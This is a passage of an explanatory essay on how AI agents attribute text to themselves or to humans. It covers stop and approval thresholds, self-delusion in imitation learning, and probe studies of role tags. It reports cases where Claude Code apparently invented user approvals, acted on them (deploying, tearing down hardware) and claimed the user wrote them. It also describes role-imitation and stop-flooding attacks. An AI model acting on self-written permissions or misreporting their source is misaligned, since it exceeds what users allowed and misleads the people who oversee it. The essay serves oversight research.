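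Comparison gets much harder when the agent's output comes back reworded. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job. Suppose the main agent tells a subagent "Don't touch the locked subfolder", and the subagent's report includes "The protected directory has to stay as it is." The report repeats the agent's own instruction in almost entirely different words. No list of weights, like the one that can describe an acoustic echo, turns the first sentence into the second. Comparing their meanings might link them, but it would also link the agent's instruction to a similar order from the user, much as the robot Alice's matching test accepted a near-copy of its speech.

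### When a person repeats the agent's words

Users often answer an agent in its own words, and the agent's questions encourage this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of why Claude Code pauses to ask the user a question. The most common reason, at 35% of pauses, was to offer a choice between approaches, and another 11% were to request approval or confirmation.

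If the agent asks, "Should I delete the copies or keep everything?" and the user types "delete the copies", the reply exactly repeats part of the agent's own output from a few seconds earlier. It also arrives just when an echo would. A canceller that matched on content would remove the reply, even though the agent was waiting for it and it shows which of the two options the user chose.

Text also can't be subtracted the way sound can, because two identical sentences in a context don't add together. When two people speak at once, the microphone picks up the sum of their voices, so removing one leaves the other. If the canceller classifies "delete the copies" as the agent's own text and removes it, nothing is left that could represent the user's choice.

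### Corrections depend on what the agent did

Subtraction would still go wrong even if the log were complete, the environment were predictable and users never reused the agent's phrases, because people issue corrections in response to the agent's behaviour.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, encountered this dependence when they tried to test new coding agents on recorded sessions. They could not simply resend the recorded user's messages, because a complaint that the agent saved its changes to the project too early makes no sense if the new agent hasn't saved them. So they built a simulated user that tracks what the real one wanted and the conditions under which each request came up. For each of 89 sessions, they ran the simulator with one agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. They scored each run on the goals it met and how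 many messages the simulated user had to send. The agent that avoided the actions did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23. The simulator's design makes this result more likely, but the result also shows how much of what a user says depends on what the agent does.

The reasons people give for interrupting fit this. According to The Decoder, 32% of interruptions of Claude Code supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% came from users who had changed their requirements.

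A system that learns to predict the results of its actions will learn to predict these reactions too. As an illustration, let a user say "stop" on 90% of the occasions when the agent starts deleting files. Information theory measures how surprising an event is as −log₂ p, where p is its probability and the unit is the bit. Write 1 for a stop and 0 for silence, and let the canceller subtract its average expectation of 0.9:

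| After the agent starts deleting | Probability | Surprise | Signal minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says "stop" | 90% | 0.15 bits | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| The user says nothing | 10% | 3.3 bits | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |

After the subtraction, the user's stop order almost disappears. The remainder is larger when the user stays silent, just as the negative image in Bell's fish appeared once he switched off the pulse. An agent that acted on the remainder would react more strongly to a missing stop order than to a real one.

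The problem gets worse as the user becomes more consistent. A user who objects to 99% of deletions leaves a remainder of 0.01 each time they object, while one who objects to a random 10% leaves 0.9. The canceller would therefore remove almost all of the signal from a user who applies a clear rule, but pass on most of it from a user who objects at random. Training it on more data would only make it remove the consistent user's objections more completely.

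Wilkins and Stathis's comparison with doing nothing also fails. If the user never says "stop" to an idle agent, the comparison attributes 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 to the agent as its own effect. A driver who runs a red light likewise causes a police officer to pull them over, but the officer still gives the order.

Real people may be much less predictable than this. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people sharing 400 web tasks with an agent. They trained models to estimate the quantity at issue, the probability that the person steps in, given the current page, the agent's proposed action and what has happened so far. Their best model reached an F1 score of 0.30 on interventions, where 1 means predicting every intervention with no false alarms. Its accuracy, 85.3%, equalled that of a rule that never predicts an intervention. The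 best simulated replies in Kim and colleagues' work scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones.

So if an agent subtracted what today's predictors expect, most interventions would remain. This protection is weak because it depends on the predictor being inaccurate. Guo and colleagues had only 1,247 steps to train on, and a company with millions of logged sessions has far more. The average also hides the cases that matter here. A user's reaction to an agent emptying a shared folder is easier to predict than their taste in toothpaste, and it is the stop signal that would be worst for the agent to miss.

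If the canceller learned in a setting where nobody intervenes, it would learn only how files and programs respond to the agent's actions. It would then leave a human order intact, because it would never have seen one follow an action. This is hard to arrange with a language model, because its training text already contains a great deal about how people respond when someone deletes their files. Speakerphones pause their learning during double-talk, but an agent cannot do the same unless it already knows that a person is talking.

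Predicting interventions is still useful if the agent does it before acting. Guo and colleagues put their model into a browser agent that asked the user to step in only where the model predicted an intervention. Sixteen participants rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier agent without that model. An agent that expects a stop has a good reason to ask first. If the stop then arrives, the agent should not give it less weight because it was expected.

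### Estimating instead of subtracting

An agent that can't remove its own output from what it observes can still estimate how likely it is that a sentence came from a person. How sure it needs to be depends on what it would do if it followed the sentence. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

A stop from the user enters the agent's context in 1 of every 10,000 steps. A look-alike, which is a sentence the agent produced that reads like a stop, enters in 1 of every 1,000 steps. A detector flags 90% of the user's stops as human and wrongly flags 5% of the look-alikes.

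In a million steps there are 100 genuine stops and 1,000 look-alikes. The detector flags 90 of the former and 50 of the latter, so the probability that a flagged sentence is genuine is

P(human | flagged) = 90 / (90 + 50) ≈ 64%

Look-alikes are ten times as common as real stop signals, so before the detector runs, the probability that a signal is a real stop is only about 9%. A detector that catches nine stops in ten is therefore less reliable than it sounds.

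Now add costs. Let ignoring a genuine stop cost 100 and halting for no reason cost 1. If p is the probability that the stop is genuine, halting is the cheaper choice when

100 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/101, or about 1%.

At 64% the agent should clearly halt. With an approval such as "Yes, delete them", the losses are reversed. Acting on a fake approval has a loss of 100, and asking again after a real one has a loss of 1. The agent should then accept only if p is above 100/101, or about 99%, so the same 64% from the sentence-checker is far too low to justify going ahead.

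The total costs over a million steps, assuming that approvals and their look-alikes are as frequent as stops and theirs, show how little this detector contributes:

| What the agent does | Cost for stops | Cost for approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Treats every such sentence as the user's | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Follows the detector | 1,050 | 5,010 |
| Treats every such sentence as its own | 10,000 | 100 |

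Following the detector is slightly worse than halting every time, because the ten genuine stops it misses outweigh the needless halts it avoids. For approvals, following it is fifty times as bad as always asking. The simple rule of treating doubtful stops as human and doubtful approvals as the agent's own does better than the detector in both columns. To meet the 99% threshold for approvals while still catching 90% of them, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.09%. Several detectors in a row could achieve this if their errors were independent, but detectors that read the same text will tend to be wrong about the same sentences.

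Real interruptions are more frequent than the 1 in 10,000 in the example. Baumann and colleagues found them in 4.5% of turns, and The Decoder gives about 5% for new users of Claude Code and 9% for experienced ones. Each turn contains many steps, so Baumann and colleagues' totals of 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user messages imply roughly one interruption per 200 calls. At that rate, a flagged stop would have a 98.9% probability of being genuine, while an equally common approval would still fall just short of the bar. However, many of these interruptions are key presses that the harness receives directly, and people interrupt an agent less when they leave it to work overnight. The example's lower rate therefore better represents an unattended agent that has to find a stop in its text.

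### Could anything then halt the agent?

If a probability of 1% is enough to stop the agent, it seems that any stray line in a log or on a web page could stop it, and that anyone could sabotage it by writing "stop" somewhere it reads.

The example already counts the needless halts caused by the agent's own look-alikes. Halting every time means one needless halt per 1,000 steps, and those halts account for the full 1,000 in the table. Each one does little harm only if "halt" means pausing and asking, with the work preserved. Su and colleagues note that a needless interrupt in their system throws away reasoning the agent had finished. The more damage a pause does, the higher the threshold for halting should be. Halfway through moving a database, a needless halt might do as much harm as a missed stop. The agent should then halt only if the probability that the stop is real is above 50%, which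 64% still passes. If the halt did twice as much harm as the missed stop, the threshold would be 67% and the agent should carry on to a safer point.

The rule also doesn't make the agent stop at every flagged sentence, because the probability that a flag is genuine falls as look-alikes become more common. Suppose the agent browses pages full of stop-like sentences, so that one turns up in 20% of its steps, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of these too. A flagged sentence is then genuine with a probability of about 0.9%, just under the threshold, and the agent should keep working. Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem than stray text. An attacker who floods the context with false stops can delay the agent and also make it ignore a genuine stop, which would no longer be credible enough to act on. A key press that goes straight to the harness doesn't have this weakness.

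Restarting needs a stricter standard than stopping. Any passenger can press the emergency button on an escalator, but only staff can restart it. If an agent paused on a doubtful sentence and then took another doubtful sentence as permission to resume, the pause would achieve nothing. The answer to "Did you ask me to stop?" is itself an approval and has to meet the 99% threshold, so a false pause at midnight can lose a night's work if nobody is there to answer. Frequent pauses also bring back the problem of people confirming without looking. The penalty of 1 for a needless halt is therefore right only while such halts are rare, so developers have reason to reduce the number of look-alikes as well as improve the detector.

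## What goes wrong in an agent's beliefs when it confuses its actions with a human's?

An agent that misjudges who wrote "stop" may halt needlessly or delete a folder after a human told it to stop. The mistake also affects what the agent believes from then on. People often intervene because they know something the agent doesn't, for example that a colleague still needs the files. The agent can infer some of that knowledge from the intervention, unless it mistakes the intervention for its own action. It can also make the opposite mistake, taking its own action for a human's and inferring knowledge that nobody had.

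*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this confusion mathematically for an agent that imitates an expert. The paper calls the result self-delusion, because the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

### Conditioning and intervening

A woman who hasn't seen the weather forecast watches a colleague, who has, pick up an umbrella. She can infer that rain is likely. If she instead tosses a coin to decide whether to take an umbrella, the result gives her no information about the weather.

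Updating a belief on the colleague's choice is conditioning, and P(rain | umbrella) is the probability of rain given that he took the umbrella. The coin toss is an intervention, which sets a variable regardless of its usual causes. Interventions are written with the do-operator, so P(rain | do(umbrella)) is the probability of rain once the coin has made her take an umbrella. It equals the probability before the toss. Her choice still has effects, such as keeping her dry if it rains, and she can learn from what happens afterward but not from the choice itself.

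### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. Here θ is the box that holds the prize, a is the box that somebody opens, and o is what they find. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The agent has learned from records of an expert who always knew θ and always opened the box with the prize, but the records leave out θ.

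When this expert opens a box, the agent always correctly predicts that the box holds the prize. But the agent's beliefs go wrong when it uses the same model to choose for itself. Not knowing θ, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random, say box 1. It then updates on this pick as if the expert had made it. In the records, the expert opened box 1 only when it held the prize, so the agent becomes certain that the prize is there, although the real chance is still 1/2. It would have become just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one.

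The agent's belief after its action depends on which of two formulas it uses:

- Conditioning on the action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each product by the total for both boxes turns it into a probability. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would open box a if the prize were in box θ. Before the agent looks inside, there is no observation o yet, so conditioning gives box 1 a weight of 1/2 × 1 and box 2 a weight of 1/2 × 0, while intervening leaves both at 1/2.

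If the agent then opens box 1 and finds the frog, conditioning breaks down because both boxes have zero weight. The agent's own pick had already ruled out box 2, and the frog rules out box 1. If the agent instead treats its pick as an intervention, it correctly concludes that the prize is in box 2.

The agent is right to drop the factor only because the prize was in its box before the agent chose. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the choice would determine where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues therefore stress that an agent must know what causes what before it can work out an intervention's effect. They compare the method to the efference copy, but treating an action as an intervention removes nothing from what the agent observes, so a user's "delete the copies" stays in the context even if it repeats the agent's own question.

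### When a human replaces the choice

Ortega and colleagues do not discuss overrides. The following variant is new here and applies their two formulas to a human who steps in.

Suppose the human knows which box holds the prize but makes mistakes, and picks the right box 90% of the time. The agent has picked box 1 at random, and the human replaces this choice with box 2. If the agent recognises the override, it should condition on it:

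P(prize in box 2 | human chose box 2) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the agent mistakes the override for its own action, it drops the factor that contains the human's knowledge, and its belief stays at 0.5. When nobody steps in, the agent can make the reverse mistake of taking its own random pick for the human's, and so add a factor that it should have left out.

| Who chose the box | Whom the agent credits | Agent's belief that the box holds the prize | Correct belief |
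|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Human | Itself | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Agent, at random | Itself | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent, at random | Human | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Missing an override makes no visible difference until the agent has to choose again. Suppose somebody removes the contents before the agent can look, and the next day the prize is in the same box as before. An agent that recognised the override picks box 2 and is right 90% of the time, while one that missed it is right half the time. After two independent overrides in favour of box 2, the agent's belief that the prize is there should be 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. An agent that mistook both overrides for its own actions would still be at 0.5, and the human would have to step in every time.

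The agent doesn't need to be sure who chose. If the probability that the human chose is q, the agent's belief in the chosen box should be 0.5 + 0.4q. A possible override with a 64% probability of being genuine, the same as the flagged stop in the earlier example, should raise that belief to about 0.76, which preserves more than half of the correction.

The 0.9 in the last row of the table is unjustified only if nobody was watching. If the human reviews every pick and lets box 1 stand because they would have chosen it too, their decision not to intervene is evidence that justifies the agent's belief of 0.9. But an agent that works overnight while the human is asleep, and assumes that they review each step, will become more confident because they don't intervene.

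Misattribution can also lower the agent's trust in the human. Suppose the human chooses correctly 90% of the time, but half the choices the agent credits to the human are its own random picks, which are right 50% of the time. The agent will measure the human's accuracy as 70% and give real corrections too little weight.

In the shared-folder example, θ is whether someone still needs the old data files. A user who types "Stop, leave the files alone" probably knows whether someone does. If the agent mistakes this message for a line of its own plan, it may still stop, but it has no new reason to think the files matter, and it may delete the backup copies an hour later.

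### Twenty pulls of a lever

Most agents act many times, so Ortega and colleagues extend the rule to a sequence. At each step the agent should choose its next action from

P(next action | do(its own past actions), past observations)

To do this, the agent keeps a probability for every possible θ and updates these only on what it observes. It then draws one θ from those probabilities and acts as the expert would if that θ were true. This method is called Thompson sampling, and under broad conditions the agent ends up behaving like the expert. To cover overrides, the agent has to treat a human's actions as observations, so that their factor P(a | θ) stays in the formula. The rule assumes the agent already knows which past actions were its own.

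Ortega and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knew the best arm pulled it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The agent imitated this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. In three runs it conditioned on its own pulls, and in three others it treated them as interventions. When it conditioned on its pulls, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of these it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of every run.

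The agent could not escape from a bad arm because each losing pull made it more confident in that arm. If it mistakes its own pull for the expert's, the odds that this arm is the best one, compared with any particular other arm, rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third, because the best arm fails 25% of the time and the others 75%. With the mistaken factor included, each losing pull instead multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2.

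Three runs of each kind are little evidence, and the printed runs don't quite fit the description. An agent that copied this expert exactly would pull its favourite arm at most 60% of the time, so 19 out of 20 is very unlikely. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested the same problem much more thoroughly, comparing the two formulas over 2,000 rounds, averaging over 100 trials and varying how often the expert and the feedback were wrong. Intervening matched the expert everywhere except where the feedback was pure noise. Conditioning worked in some settings and failed in others, and a small change in either error rate could change the result. In one failing case the agent picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in only a fifth of the trials.

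More reliable feedback can correct an agent that conditions on its own pulls. If the feedback were right 95% of the time, a loss would multiply the odds by 6 × 1/19, or about a third, and the agent would soon try another arm. Swamy and colleagues found that a less reliable expert also helps. When the expert often errs, an action is weak evidence about θ, so an agent that mistakes its own action for the expert's misleads itself less. By the same reasoning, an agent that attributes its own guesses to a human overseer does more damage when that person's judgement is better.

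### Teaching a network the difference

These simulations used formulas in which the programmer could simply delete a factor. A neural network has no such factor to delete. It receives the history and outputs probabilities, so training has to teach it to ignore its own actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues propose two training signals:

- **Factual teaching** is for observations. The network predicts what will happen next, the environment responds, and the network receives a penalty of −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability it gave to what happened.
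- **Counterfactual teaching** is for actions. The network predicts the expert's action and then draws an action of its own, which goes into the history. The expert, who knows θ, now reveals what they would have done, and the network receives a penalty of −log P(ā), where ā is the expert's action. The training program then discards ā and continues from the network's own action.

The method is called "counterfactual" because its penalty depends on an action that nobody carried out. It works because the network chose all the actions in its history without knowing θ, so those actions contain no clues to θ beyond those in the earlier observations. A network that treats them as clues predicts the expert badly and incurs a higher penalty. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network with the lowest possible penalty has learned the intervening formula, but they did not train one.

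Swamy and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots are the nearest test. An expert knew how fast a robot should run, while the learner could observe only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. When trained on recordings of the expert, the learner did worse on average if it was given the last five time steps, including the actions, because it tended to repeat what it had just done. A learner trained with DAgger, in which the expert says what they would do in situations the learner has reached, showed no such sharp decline.

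Recordings alone aren't enough for counterfactual teaching, because once the learner chooses a different action from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the learner's action doesn't help, because the hidden θ may be different there. Ortega and colleagues call this an open problem that more data can't solve without assumptions about the hidden factor. However, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that agents trained only on an expert's recorded behaviour could learn to run experiments in new situations, provided they could act at test time. An experiment gives the agent an observation it can safely condition on.

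Ortega and colleagues treat a language model's tokens as actions and the user's tokens as observations. They advise regarding a token and its intervened version, the same token produced by the model, as entirely different symbols. If each symbol can be 0 or 1, there are 2³ = 8 possible histories of length three. If each symbol also has one of two authors, there are 4³ = 64, and the network has to learn the right prediction for all of them. It can do this only if the input identifies the author of each symbol. Role tags provide this information in current models. If a harness records a human's override as the model's own tool call, the network receives the wrong symbol.

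### When the confusion does no harm

The two formulas give the same answer if the agent already knows θ, because it then has nothing left to infer from anyone's action. They also agree if the expert's behaviour doesn't depend on anything hidden, because P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels out.

A hidden factor often does little harm because observations soon reveal it. When the agent opens box 1 in the override variant and looks inside, it knows where the prize is, whoever it thinks made the choice. Similarly, a coding agent that mistakes its own bug fix for an expert's may be briefly overconfident, but if it runs a thorough set of tests, a failed test will correct it.

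Human signals often concern facts that an agent can't discover by testing. The contents of a folder may not show that a colleague plans to use a file next week, or that the user promised a client not to touch a database. The user may intervene because the agent could not have found this out, and the signal is then the agent's only evidence. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that it's tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. The assistant has counted its own first guess as evidence about the menu, when only the customer's words should count.

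### Do language models delude themselves?

A direct test would show a language model the same choice twice, described once as its own random pick and once as an informed human's pick, and ask each time how likely the choice is to be right. Published studies have come close to this test but have not run it.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, measured self-delusion in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained it on games in which experts who knew the code opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of the code were always the same, and five changed at random from game to game. The experts never had to retry a switch, so the network learned to predict that the lock would open once a player had set the last five. When it played by itself, it had to guess those five, yet it still predicted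 success. The researchers measured the gap between the network's predictions of success and the true probabilities, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the network trained on its own games, with the failed ones marked as failures. The network stopped predicting that its guesses would be right, but its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had to guess the five random settings.

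Douglas and colleagues suggest that post-training may do the same for language models. In post-training, developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict collected text, into an assistant, often by rewarding good outputs. Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale models to later work.

Language models rely on their own earlier output in ways that resemble self-delusion. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models changed their answers after advice in 17.2% of cases when they could see their first answer, and in 33.2% when it was hidden. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B, a small model, kept choosing whichever slot-machine arm appeared most often in its context, even when its rewards were low. The 27B version mostly avoided this but still stopped exploring too early.

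In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong totals into the record of each model's earlier answers. The more errors this record contained, the more new errors the model made at turn 100. One explanation, which fits Ortega and colleagues' theory well, is that mistakes in ordinary text are evidence of a careless author, who will probably make more. The hidden factor would then be the author's competence. Sinha and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they also attribute the effect to training models to predict likely text.

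In the experiment, the earlier errors affected larger models at least as much as smaller ones, but they did not affect "thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer. It isn't clear whether training taught the thinking models to discount their own record or they just had room to work out each sum properly. Frontier models that answered without thinking did show the effect. Developers normally post-train such models before release, so ordinary post-training does not seem to be enough to remove it.

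Indirect evidence also suggests that post-training gives models something they would need to treat their own text differently. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models, unlike base models, react differently to text they generated themselves. But a model can react to its own text and still believe it. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on slot-machine problems earned more overall than untrained ones but were more likely to fail badly because they stopped exploring too soon. Their choices alone don't show whether they held a false belief about the best arm or were just unwilling to take risks. To find out, a researcher would also have to ask them what payout they expected.

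Some post-training can make a model's own false claims more persistent. Ortega and colleagues warned that a model that retrains on its own text will only confirm its delusions. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions and rewarded them for correct final answers. They collected false statements from the reasoning that led to those answers and later tested the models on them with multiple-choice questions. After the training step that rewarded these statements, the models chose them 4.83 percentage points more often on average than before it. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points.

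Feedback probably explains why this result differs from that of the padlock experiment. Douglas and colleagues marked every failed game as a failure, so their network learned what its guesses led to. Atmakuru and Goyal's training rewarded everything the model had written before a correct final answer. The models remembered false claims almost equally well whether they had immediately retracted them or let them stand.

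## Do language models track which text is labelled as their own?

In 2026, users of Claude Code published cases in which the agent seems to have written a human's decision itself and then acted on it. Whether a language model can avoid this depends partly on how well it tracks role tags, the labels in its context that attribute text to an author. These labels don't always match the actual author, so a model that tracks them perfectly might still be unable to recognise its own writing.

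### Approvals that no user gave

In January 2026 the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. As he recounts in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), the agent found five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that he had written the message. In another session it asked whether to repeat an incomplete search for flights, then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that he would check the missing routes himself.

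Three months later, Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) added two cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive Nvidia processor, and then claimed the user had given the instruction. In the other, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as approval to save the changes.

The flight search is a false stop, and Dwyer only had to ask again. The other three are false permissions. Dwyer was running his agents with permission prompts switched off, so they could act on the sentence without any other check.

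Dwyer suspects that the harness somehow labels the model's internal reasoning as a message from the user. If so, the order appears under the user tag in the model's history, and the model's repeated claim that Dwyer wrote it matches its context. Harnesses do put text that no user typed under the user tag, such as the abort notice in Codex and the false "continue" messages in Cursor. Claude Code can also draft the user's next message, and a draft that entered the history without the user's consent would look much like "Please deploy". This last explanation is a guess, and neither of Dwyer's posts raises it.

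The fault could also lie in the model, which may have written the sentence in its own turn, under the correct tag, and later treated it as the user's. After Dwyer's second post, readers told him of similar mix-ups in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website, which doesn't run Claude Code's harness. They also noticed that the mix-ups tended to happen as a conversation neared the context limit. That fits a model losing track of a long text, though harnesses also rewrite long histories and could mislabel something then. In a plain-language account of their work, Ye and colleagues favor the model explanation and call this a known pattern in Claude, but they don't measure it there.

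The exact text that the harness sent to the model would show which of the two was at fault in any single case. If "Please deploy" appears under the user tag, the harness is at fault, and if it appears under the assistant tag, the model is. A screenshot of the interface doesn't show the tags.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a wave of complaints to three changes: a lower default for reasoning effort, an instruction to write less, and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. The update doesn't mention misattributed messages. The bug shows that a harness can damage the record of a model's reasoning, but it removed reasoning instead of relabelling it, and Anthropic introduced it on 26 March, two months after Dwyer's first cases.

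These cases are anecdotes, so nobody can compute a rate from them. Dwyer saw the problem a few times in one day and then not again for months. He suspects that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

### Probes that learn only the tag

The model explanation holds only if a model can receive a sentence under the correct tag and still treat it as someone else's. Ye and colleagues looked for this inside open-weight models, whose calculations anyone can inspect because the developers publish the parameters. Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a token from its hidden state.

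A probe trained to identify roles from ordinary conversations could learn writing style instead of the tags, because text under the user tag usually also sounds like a user. So Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text, none of it from conversations, and wrapped each passage in five different tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The five copies contain the same words, so the probe can distinguish them only by the tag's effect on the hidden states. The researchers also added random filler to even out the positions, because an assistant's answer normally comes later in the text, after a block of reasoning.

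For a token with hidden state **h**, the probe gives role r the probability

P(r | **h**) = exp(**w**ᵣ·**h** + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(**w**ₛ·**h** + bₛ)

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant b for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the assistant role "Assistantness". The probability of the reasoning role is "CoTness", after chain of thought, the usual name for a model's written reasoning.

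They then applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran the same words through the model three times: with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single user tag. These are the average scores for the role each stretch originally had:

| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All under the user tag |
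|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning, CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages, Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's replies, Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the tags hardly changed the probes' scores, even though the probes had learned only from tags. False tags also had little effect. With all the text under the user tag, the reasoning scored only 2% for Userness and the replies 1%.

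The pattern held for 200 conversations and four mid-sized models. People had written the user messages, and each model wrote its own replies. When the whole conversation was inside a tool tag, the users' messages still scored 76–88% for Userness and the models' replies 85–98% for Assistantness. Ye and colleagues conclude that a role's typical style and its tag shift the hidden states in the same direction, and that style has the stronger effect. They call the result role confusion. Attackers can exploit it by imitating a trusted role, and attacks succeeded more often when the probes scored the imitation higher for that role.

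However, a high score doesn't prove that the model has lost the label. Every training passage was identical under all five tags, so training didn't teach the probe to ignore style. The probe may respond to style even if the model keeps the true label elsewhere in its hidden states. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two signals are the same only to the extent that they overlap along the probe's direction. Still, the link with successful attacks shows that what the probe measures matters for behaviour.

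An agent that rereads its own notes file is in the same position as these models when their replies are wrapped in a tool tag. If the model judges authorship by style, it will correctly treat notes it wrote as its own, but it will also mistake notes written by a colleague's agent for its own.

### One text under three labels

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the label from that of style in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions without "I", "you" or instructions, such as a list of the entries on a ledger page. They presented each text once as the assistant's message, once as the user's and once as a system message. None of the 25 open-weight models they tested had written the texts, so a model that claimed one as its own was relying on the label.

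Li and colleagues first checked whether the assistant label sets a text apart in the hidden states. Let D_AU be the distance between the hidden states of the same text under the assistant and user labels, and define D_AS and D_US in the same way, with S for system. The ratio for the assistant label is

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

If the user and system versions lie 4 units apart and the assistant version lies 10 units from each, R_A is 4/10 = 0.4. The ratios for the user and system labels are both 10/7, or about 1.4. R_A is the smallest because the assistant version is far from the other two, which are closer together. A layer counts as marking the model's own text if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the test texts, and a model counts if at least one layer beyond the first third meets this test. Li and colleagues call the mark a self-index and found it in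 13 of the 25 models.

They also asked each model who had written the message: the assistant, the user or the system. Li and colleagues count a model as recognising its own messages if it answers "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for texts under its own label than for either of the others. Seven models met this standard, and all seven had the self-index. Six had the index but did not recognise their messages, and twelve had neither. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven would fall among the 13 is

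C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of n. The calculation treats the models as independent, which is generous, since two of the seven are gpt-oss models and two belong to the Qwen 3.8 family.

The word "recognise" covers very different abilities:

| Model | Answers "you" for its own label | Highest rate for another label |
|---|---|---|
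| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |

EXAONE disowned about five out of six messages that carried its own label. Most of the errors in the table are of this kind, and models seldom claimed a text that carried someone else's label. All the models except MiMo wrote out reasoning before giving these answers, which made a large difference for some of them. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next claimed 15% of its own messages and 14% of the others. But reasoning didn't help models that lacked the index. Eight such models could reason, and none claimed more than 8% of its own messages.

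The label also affected the models' predictions when nobody asked about it. Li and colleagues compared each model's next-token predictions under the three labels at every position in the text. In the models that recognised their messages, the assistant label changed these predictions a median of 5.1 times as much as switching between user and system did. The median was 1.3 times for models that had only the index and 0.46 times for those with neither.

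Capability doesn't explain which models have the index. Having it was unrelated to a model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions and only weakly related to its total size. Qwen3.8-27B has the index, but Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B don't, even though all three share an architecture. Li and colleagues suspect that training as an agent produces the index, because an agent does better if it can distinguish its own records from everything else. They haven't tested this, but comparing the same model before and after such training would test it.

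### What belongs to the label

The models may be reacting to formatting rather than to the role's name. Many chat formats add something else to the assistant's messages, such as an empty block where the reasoning would have been. All seven models in the table use such a format. When Li and colleagues removed the empty block from Qwen3.8-27B's message, the probability that it claimed the text without reasoning fell from 79% to 10%.

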